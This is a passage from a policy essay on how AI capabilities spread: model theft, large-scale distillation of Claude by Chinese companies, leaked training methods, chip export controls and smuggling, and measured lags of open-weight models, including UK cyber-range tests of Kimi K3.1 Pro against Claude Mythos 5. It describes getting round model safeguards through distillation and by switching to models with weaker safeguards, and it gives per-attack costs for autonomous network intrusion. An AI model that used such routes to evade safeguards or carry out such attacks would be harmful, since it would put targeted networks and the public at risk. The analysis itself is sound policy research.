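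The number of new holders after a theft depends on the thief. A state that steals a model has a reason to guard it, much as Kurchatov kept the stolen atomic papers to himself, so the theft may add only one holder. If the thief posts the weights online, the effect is the same as if the developer had published them. The police could in principle recover a stolen model by seizing every copy, but they would have to act before the thief sent one out of their reach, and they could not be sure they had found them all.

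### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A company sends many requests to the stronger model, records the answers and trains a weaker model to answer in the same way. This process does not copy the stronger model's weights. Developers regularly distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is controversial when a company distils a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

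In an early example of distillation, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 in March 2023 to make a model called Alpaca, according to CFG. They trained Meta's LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model. The $600 did not include the cost of developing LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. The researchers later took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for making it are still public.

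Since then, distillation has reached an industrial scale. OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that Chinese competitors are distilling its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers.

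| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company that resold access to Claude to collect such transcripts.

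Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. Adding this to the later figure would count some exchanges twice. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

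All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports American restrictions on selling them chips. But three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also made the accusation in a joint advisory in September. The advisory names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy.

The advisory's evidence on DeepSeek is weaker than its conclusion. The advisory lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3. Several of the American models, including GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. Their answers might have improved later versions, but they cannot explain why the original R1 was so good.

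The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability a company gained from them. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. General reasoning ability carries over from one subject to another. If that is right, a developer cannot prevent the spread of dangerous abilities just by refusing to answer dangerous questions.

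Distillation does not copy Claude's safeguards the way it copies its abilities. Anthropic's screening systems stay on its own servers, and the company that trains the new model decides which requests that model will refuse. If the company then publishes the weights, nobody supervises how people use the copied abilities, as Anthropic did when they were available only through Claude. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude transcripts to train several recent versions of Qwen. Airbnb uses Qwen models, but it may be running other versions.

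Even so, distillation takes far more resources than copying a file. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million made it look as though almost anyone could catch up. The three agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek itself excluded its earlier research and experiments from the figure. The paper cites an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and it attributes part of DeepSeek's success to better methods rather than copied answers. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips.

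Distillation also requires access to the model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which are closed to the general public. When Anthropic released a new model to ordinary customers during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer can therefore keep an ability from distillers only by also keeping it from most paying customers.

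Less drastic defences have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. Zhipu tried to acquire cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A careful developer can therefore protect its own model, but it cannot stop the ability from spreading if a competitor with a similar model is less careful.

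### Leaked and published ideas

A company that learns how a rival trained its model gets the method but not the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can be much smaller than a weights file. Experts at the group's workshop thought the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was compact enough that someone could have given it away in a casual conversation at a party. Limiting the speed of outgoing data would not prevent that kind of leak.

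Ideas are also harder to confine because more people need them. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, and most staff can work without direct access to them. But researchers have to discuss their methods, so the ideas end up in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The OpenAI engineer's alleged recording device threatened this kind of information.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a figure that helps to show what the ideas are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months. There are one and a half such periods in a year, so over a year the requirement fell by a factor of

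2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

A developer that missed a year of new ideas would therefore have needed almost three times as much compute to get the same result. Unlike stolen weights, the ideas would also improve every later model the developer trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that made language models much easier to use. A spy who stole it before its inventors published it could have improved any model the spy's employer was able to train, but would not have had a model to run.

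Situational Awareness made a stronger claim in 2024, that American developers' secrets could soon be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times the compute. At the rate above, a tenfold advantage would take about 27 months of progress and a hundredfold advantage more than four years. To be that far behind, a rival would have to miss all of that progress, including the ideas that other developers published. The essay also predicted a few unusually large breakthroughs, which an average rate would not capture. Without them, a tenfold advantage looks optimistic and a hundredfold one very unlikely.

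A stolen new training method is of little use to a group that lacks a large supply of chips, suitable data and experienced engineers. The group could sell the method to a richer buyer, but the buyer would then gain the capability. Leaked ideas therefore mostly help companies and states that are already close to the frontier.

Nobody can take back a leaked idea, and AI developers have often published their own ideas deliberately. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and companies worldwide have built on it since. According to the essay Situational Awareness, the leading companies had stopped publishing their main advances by 2024. The essay argued that companies could protect new secrets because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a breakthrough. It cited trading firms that keep their advantage even though an employee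 could explain their methods to a competitor in an hour.

Protecting ideas from a major intelligence service would take much stricter security than a trading firm uses. The strictest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define includes isolated buildings, government-style vetting, on-site housing and limits on travel. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worth the lost productivity. Wartime Los Alamos had many of these features, and Fuchs and Hall still leaked the bomb's design. Strict security would probably work better for ideas that few people know and that lose their value quickly, because it would only have to hold for a short time.

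### Independent rediscovery

A rival may also reach a capability without taking anything from the first developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include how soon this happens in what they call an insight's "shelf life". They say some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. They give no measured average, which would be hard to produce because nobody outside a company knows when it discovered a method it never published.

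Rivals rarely start from complete ignorance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can detect some ideas by watching how a product behaves. For example, once one company had released a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, others knew that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. Soviet leaders learned the same about the atomic bomb from Hiroshima, but they could not buy an American bomb and study it, whereas anyone with an account can examine a commercial AI model in detail.

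Rediscovery is still not certain. An AI company could abandon a good method after one badly run experiment, much as wartime German physicists gave up on graphite. But the Germans had few opportunities to learn from others, while AI researchers read one another's papers and often move between companies. Many well-funded companies are working on the same problems, so they are unlikely to all miss an important idea for long.

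Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company rediscovered a method, heard about it or distilled the result. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities they extracted from American models, and that observers wrongly credit this progress to innovation. The scale of the distillation campaigns makes this plausible for some abilities. But a company can distil a competitor's model and also have good ideas of its own, and outsiders can't tell from the number of exchanges with the model how much each contributed. This matters for policy because closing fraudulent accounts slows only the distillation.

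Rediscovering an ability also takes less compute as time passes. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, a training run that takes 100 units today will take about 35 in a year and 12.5 in two. The rate comes from language models up to 2023 and may not hold for any particular dangerous ability. But a company that starts late can use methods others have since published, so it will usually need less compute than the first developer did.

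Premise 3 does not apply to a newcomer that trains its own model from scratch, because it copies nothing. It has to gather data, hire engineers and pay for a full training run, which takes a large number of advanced chips.

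## Whether computing power can play the part of fissile material

Premise 3 is right that copying a finished model takes no scarce material. But training a model takes computing power, which comes from chips that somebody has to make, sell and ship, so the argument is wrong to treat AI as having no material bottleneck. If governments could withhold chips as they once withheld uranium, AI might spread more slowly than the five-premise argument predicts.

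*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling chips. It argues that chips can be detected and counted, that people can be denied access to them, and that very few companies make them. Finished models, by contrast, are hard to detect and count.

### Four properties of chips

Chips are easiest to detect in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Finding out what happens inside a data centre is harder. Most large ones house ordinary servers, and a satellite image does not show whether a building is training a model or storing photographs. An operator could also put an AI cluster underground, though no case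 of this was known in 2024.

Chips are excludable because whoever has them can refuse to sell or rent them, or can unplug them. While one customer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. A published method or weights file is not excludable, and many people can use it at once.

Chips are simple to count in principle, since each type has a known speed. Analysts usually convert them into *H100-equivalents*, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. But someone has to know where the chips are and who is using them. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

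The supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than any in the nuclear industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues.

Chip design has become less concentrated since Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it develops with Google in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

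### Enriching uranium and training a model

Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with training an AI model. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into reactor fuel or bomb material. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to train a model that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them at several points.

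Sastry and colleagues themselves note that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium. A data centre uses chips to process data, much as an enrichment plant uses centrifuges to process uranium. This correction makes the parallel more accurate but less encouraging, because centrifuges eroded the nuclear bottleneck.

Nuclear inspectors use the term *breakout time* for the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A cluster of chips has a rough equivalent. Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose that a run takes 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100. With 30,000 chips, the run takes

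10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or 96 days. With 1,000 chips it takes about eight years, by which time the model would be long out of date. In this sense a shortage of chips can stop a developer from training a frontier model, just as a shortage of centrifuges can stop a state from building a bomb soon.

### Where chips differ from uranium

A bomb uses up its fissile material, but an AI chip can train one model after another. Smuggling 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium supplies roughly enough for one weapon, while smuggling a thousand AI chips supplies the capacity to keep training models. The chips do lose value relative to newer ones. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a fixed stock soon becomes a small share of the world's compute, although it can still do everything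 it could before.

Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, so a government that makes it attracts suspicion. AI chips have many, and the same chips can train a customer-service model or a model that breaks into networks. No property of a chip reveals its owner's purpose the way uranium's enrichment level does. Withholding chips also does more harm than withholding highly enriched uranium, because most of the companies that go without them would have done nothing dangerous.

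Border guards can look for nuclear material with radiation detectors, and inspectors can compare the radiation from a sample with the known properties of uranium and plutonium. Neither method works on chips, because they do not emit radiation.

The largest difference between chips and fissile material may be that customers can use chips without possessing them. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, which developers use over the internet. A company can also enrich uranium for a foreign customer, but it has to ship the product, which inspectors can weigh. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre can download the model's weights and keep them even if the data centre later cuts off its access.

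### Makers and users

Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so a shortage limits everyone who wants a bomb, but a shortage of chips mainly limits the developers who train models. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. If a copy needs 30 chips, a group with a thousandth of the chips in the example above could run the model but could not have trained it. It could also rent the chips by the hour.

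Compute still limits how many copies of a model its holder can run. If each copy needs 30 chips, 10,000 chips would run about 330 copies at once. Reasoning models tighten this limit because they do more calculation for each answer. Most of the compute in large data centres already goes to running models rather than training them, and Sastry and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate of 80 to 90 percent.

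How much a limit on computing power matters depends on the kind of harm. Someone searching thousands of company networks for weaknesses at once needs many copies of a model, while a novice who wants help with a pathogen needs only one. Publishing a model's weights also loosens the limit, because thousands of people can each run a copy on separate machines without anyone owning a large cluster.

Some dangerous models need little compute. Sastry and colleagues mention specialised models with narrow abilities, such as those for military uses, and accept that controls on large clusters would not cover them.

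### A requirement that shrinks every year

The amount of U-235 in a bomb is set by physics and has changed little in eighty years. The amount of compute needed for a given AI capability falls constantly, because researchers find better methods. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

after three years.

The best long-run estimate, a halving about every eight months, is slightly slower. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023. That makes four and a half halvings in three years, so the requirement would fall to

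10^26 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24.

To measure such a rate, researchers collect models of different ages with known training compute and known scores on a fixed test, such as predicting the next word in a standard text. They fit a formula that relates score to compute and date, and use it to calculate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's score.

The result is an average that ends in 2023 and does not track any particular dangerous skill. Distilled models also make it less reliable, since they look very efficient only because much of their ability comes from models that someone else trained. Some of the best methods help large training runs more than small ones, so a group with few chips may gain less than the average suggests.

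The table gives results for several rates, assuming a 100-day run on H100s and a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, excluding cooling.

| Compute needed for the capability | Operations after three years | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 × 10^26 | 29,000 | 37 MW |
| Halves every 12 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 4.6 MW |
| Halves every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 1.6 MW |
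| Falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.4 MW |
| Halves every 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 | 0.6 MW |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the number of chips needed falls by seven-eighths in three years. At the eight-month rate, a project that once needed a large, conspicuous data centre would fit into a small one that few people would notice.

Chip performance per dollar also doubles every two to two and a half years, according to Sastry and colleagues. Together with the eight-month rate for better AI methods, this would cut the cost of the run by a factor of more than 50 in three years, for example from $100 million to less than $2 million. The centrifuge made enrichment more efficient by about the same factor, but only once. At the eight-month rate, better AI methods alone produce a gain of that size in less than four years.

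Chips are still just as important at the frontier, because developers use better methods to build more capable models as well as to save money. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. A developer with few chips can therefore match older frontier models but not current ones. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads and who gets it, rather than whether it spreads.

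### American export rules

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the rules, which have changed direction several times.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

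A year after the framework came out, Washington loosened the rules for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The most important of these chips was the H200, which has more memory than the H100 but about the same raw speed. The conditions were that shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to American users, and that buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote customers (Federal Register, 2026).

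In July a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

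Nvidia gave no reason, but by then Beijing was restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. For this one product, the Chinese government had become a bigger obstacle to sales than the American government. A state that wanted a bomb would hardly turn away enriched uranium, but China can restrict chip imports because it expects to make its own chips.

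### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States still bans sales to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are better than the H200, but smugglers have supplied some. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time, and roughly what the American developer xAI had. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI expects the true total to be higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

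The best public estimate of how many chips reached China illegally has a range of more than five to one. The median would be about a third of all China's AI compute, and at the top of the range, most of that compute would be contraband. This uncertainty is evidence against the idea that chips are easy to count, even though their makers know exactly how many they sold.

Customs records provide an independent hint of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can disagree for other reasons.

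In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors charged three men in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) describes a new indictment, made public on 8 December, that added a Chinese electronics executive. It alleges that a Japanese front company bought more than 1,000 servers, some with restricted chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for shipment to the Singaporean company Megaspeed. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, while another of the original defendants signed a plea agreement in September.

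Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains that, until recently, American rules on physical exports left this kind of remote access largely open, which many members of Congress saw as a loophole. A bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House.

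BIS itself moved to close the loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that, according to its text, the rule will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The details come from a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

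- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Most buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence for advanced chips, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will go elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt.
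- BIS formally withdrew most of the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

"Significant" compute means more than 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then three years from now the same chips could match the capability of that run in less than six months. BIS would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep it equally strict, and each reduction would cover more ordinary customers.

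The United States restricts the export of equipment used to make AI models but no longer has a specific export classification for model weights. By contrast, governments that try to stop nuclear proliferation restrict both centrifuges and the enriched uranium they produce.

### Chips made in China

China's own chip production is the most likely long-term way around the American controls, but it was still well behind in 2026. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an essay from around the time Washington opened H200 sales, describes the Ascend 910C as Huawei's best available chip, with about 60 percent of the H100's performance. TSMC in Taiwan is believed to have made it, in breach of the export rules. Huawei did not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027.

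The essay also cites an average of several forecasts for Huawei's production in 2026, equal to about 390,000 H200s. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter alone were about five times Huawei's forecast production for all of 2026. The Huawei figure is a forecast and leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but the gap is too wide for either limitation to change the conclusion.

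China is held back because it cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, which ASML took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By contrast, a few engineers and technicians can build a centrifuge of 1960s design. Frontier chipmaking is therefore harder to copy than uranium enrichment has been for the past fifty years, and the chip bottleneck may last longer than its many leaks suggest. The bottleneck also depends on American allies, and bills in the Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

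### Is a leaky bottleneck worth having?

Horowitz and Kahn deny that compute can do for AI what fissile material did for the bomb. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can get only from them. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them in large numbers, and the few companies that now dominate the supply chain will not do so forever. China has a strong economic incentive to catch up. Better methods can also make up for missing chips, and chips may matter less if adding more compute stops producing large gains.

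Most of this objection has held up since it was written in June 2025, especially the point about smuggling. The last possibility looks less likely, given how fast companies are still adding computing power. But the objection sets a higher standard than uranium met. Some countries got around the limits on nuclear material too, but the limits still mattered because they caused delays that gave governments time to bargain and make threats.

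Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls give a country "a window of time" before its competitors catch up. A simple formula gives a sense of its length. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, a rival with 1/*k* of the compute it needs today has to wait

8 × log₂ *k* months.

A rival with half the computing power it needs waits eight months, and one with a quarter waits sixteen. Acquiring more chips in the meantime shortens the wait.

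The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much time the United States has lost to smuggling. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones multiplies the total by 1.55, which shortens the wait by about five months. The low estimate shortens it by two and a half months and the high estimate by ten. This calculation assumes that China's chips form a single pool for training. They actually belong to many companies and mostly run existing models, so the effect on any one developer could be larger or smaller. Still, the estimate suggests that large-scale smuggling has weakened the controls without making them useless.

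A delay of months or a few years is short by nuclear standards, but chip controls can impose a new one with each generation of models, unless developers short of chips can copy or distil those models. A state, by contrast, needs to solve the problem of fissile material only once.

The window also lasts only as long as developers with enough chips keep their weights closed. Horowitz and Kahn note that if open-weight models not far behind the frontier are good enough for most business, military and illicit purposes, states will have much less reason to collect restricted chips. A criminal group that wants a dangerous capability does not need to train a model if one well-supplied company, in any country, publishes a suitable one.

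## How long a lead lasts

According to premise 4, an AI capability will reach more holders than the bomb did, and sooner. The claim about speed depends on the lag between the first holder and later ones. The dates of nuclear tests give this lag directly for the bomb, but researchers have to infer it for AI from models' scores on a set of tasks, and the result varies with the tasks they choose.

### From one nuclear test to the next

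The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. The next three countries took much longer.

| Country | First atomic test | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | 87 months |
| France | February 1960 | 175 months |
| China | October 1964 | 231 months |

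In this period a new country tested a bomb about once every five years. The table also makes the spread look faster than it was, because it includes only countries that succeeded. Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb. Two of them, Germany and Japan, have never built one.

The American-Soviet lag was shorter for fusion weapons. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an equivalent design three years later. But in August 1953 the Soviet Union had already tested a weaker design that drew part of its energy from fusion. If that counts as a match, the lag was only nine months. Deciding when a rival has caught up is harder still for AI, because models improve gradually and there is no clear event, like a test explosion, when a model reaches a given ability.

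### Reading a lag off test scores

Researchers measure how far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones by giving many models the same tasks. The lag is the time between the release of a leading open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model to reach its score. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached a score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first closed model to reach it.

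Researchers can measure a lag only after it has ended, so a figure published today describes how quickly open-weight developers matched the closed models of several months ago. They may match today's models faster or more slowly. Luck can also make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score has often had some luck on the test, and closed models get more chances to pass early this way because most benchmarks include more of them than open models.

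In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its first public estimate of how far the best open-weight models trail the leading models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also used a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. This attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

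This estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. But on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at its release.

Other measurements, including those of general ability, give lags of similar length. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2.

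| Ability | Lag in months | Measured by | Published or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 | Epoch AI | October 2025 |
| General | 4 | Epoch AI | May 2026 |
| General | 6 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 |
| Cyber | 4 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 |
| Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI | July 2026 |
| Assembling furniture from photographs | 7 | Epoch AI | September 2026 |
| Cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI | October 2026 |

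Measurements differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in general ability, and they show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly. But every estimate of the gap is well under a year.

The individual figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in the first months of 2026. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about the same, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, yet Epoch AI's average lag is four months. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Errors in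 the index probably shift most models in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than single scores, but a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag is still too small to mean much.

These lags are much shorter than a shortage of computing power alone would produce. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, a developer with one-eleventh of the compute should need about

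8 × log₂ 11 ≈ 28 months

to catch up. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but it would have to be several times too high to remove the discrepancy. Distillation is one likely explanation, and faster improvement in training methods since 2023 is another. Either way, the chip shortage has held Chinese developers back less than the formula suggests.

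### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares an open-weight model with a closed one that Anthropic tightly controls. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). AISI confirms that the weights came out in November. The lag was therefore about four and a half months from release to release, or nearly five until anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

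AISI had both models attack three new cyber ranges. It switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi as Moonshot supplied it. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of attempts on each range.

| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with basic protections, starting from inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
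| Doing Life Advanced | A better-protected version, starting from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A network with no known way to break in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. An attacker would also have to pay for failures. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the price of a success on Doing Life is

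10 × $42 ÷ 3 = $140,

and on the advanced version it is $420. Few criminal groups would find either sum an obstacle.

With ten attempts per model, the success counts are poor evidence that Kimi and Mythos 5 are equally good. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and two in ten with about 3 to 56 percent. If Mythos 5 really succeeded half the time and Kimi a quarter of the time, Kimi would still do at least as well as Mythos 5 in about one in six tests of this size. The progress they made on each attempt is better evidence. On Doing Life, Kimi reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19, so a large difference between them on this range is unlikely.

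Kimi completed the basic attack three times, so people who download it have a model that can sometimes break into such a network unaided. A single success would have been enough to show this, but failures are harder to interpret. A model that could break into Zero Energy in a fifth of its attempts would still have about a 7 percent chance of failing twelve times in a row.

The ranges were also easier targets than many real companies. They had no active defenders, human or automated, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI cautions that success on the two Doing Life ranges does not necessarily mean that a model could break into a well-defended network.

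The best closed models had already advanced further by the time AISI published the comparison. A week earlier, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could both break into Zero Energy. However, Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a general-ability index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks the model fourth out of 215 at a similar price. An open-weight model can match a closed one on general tests and still fail at an attack the closed model can carry out.

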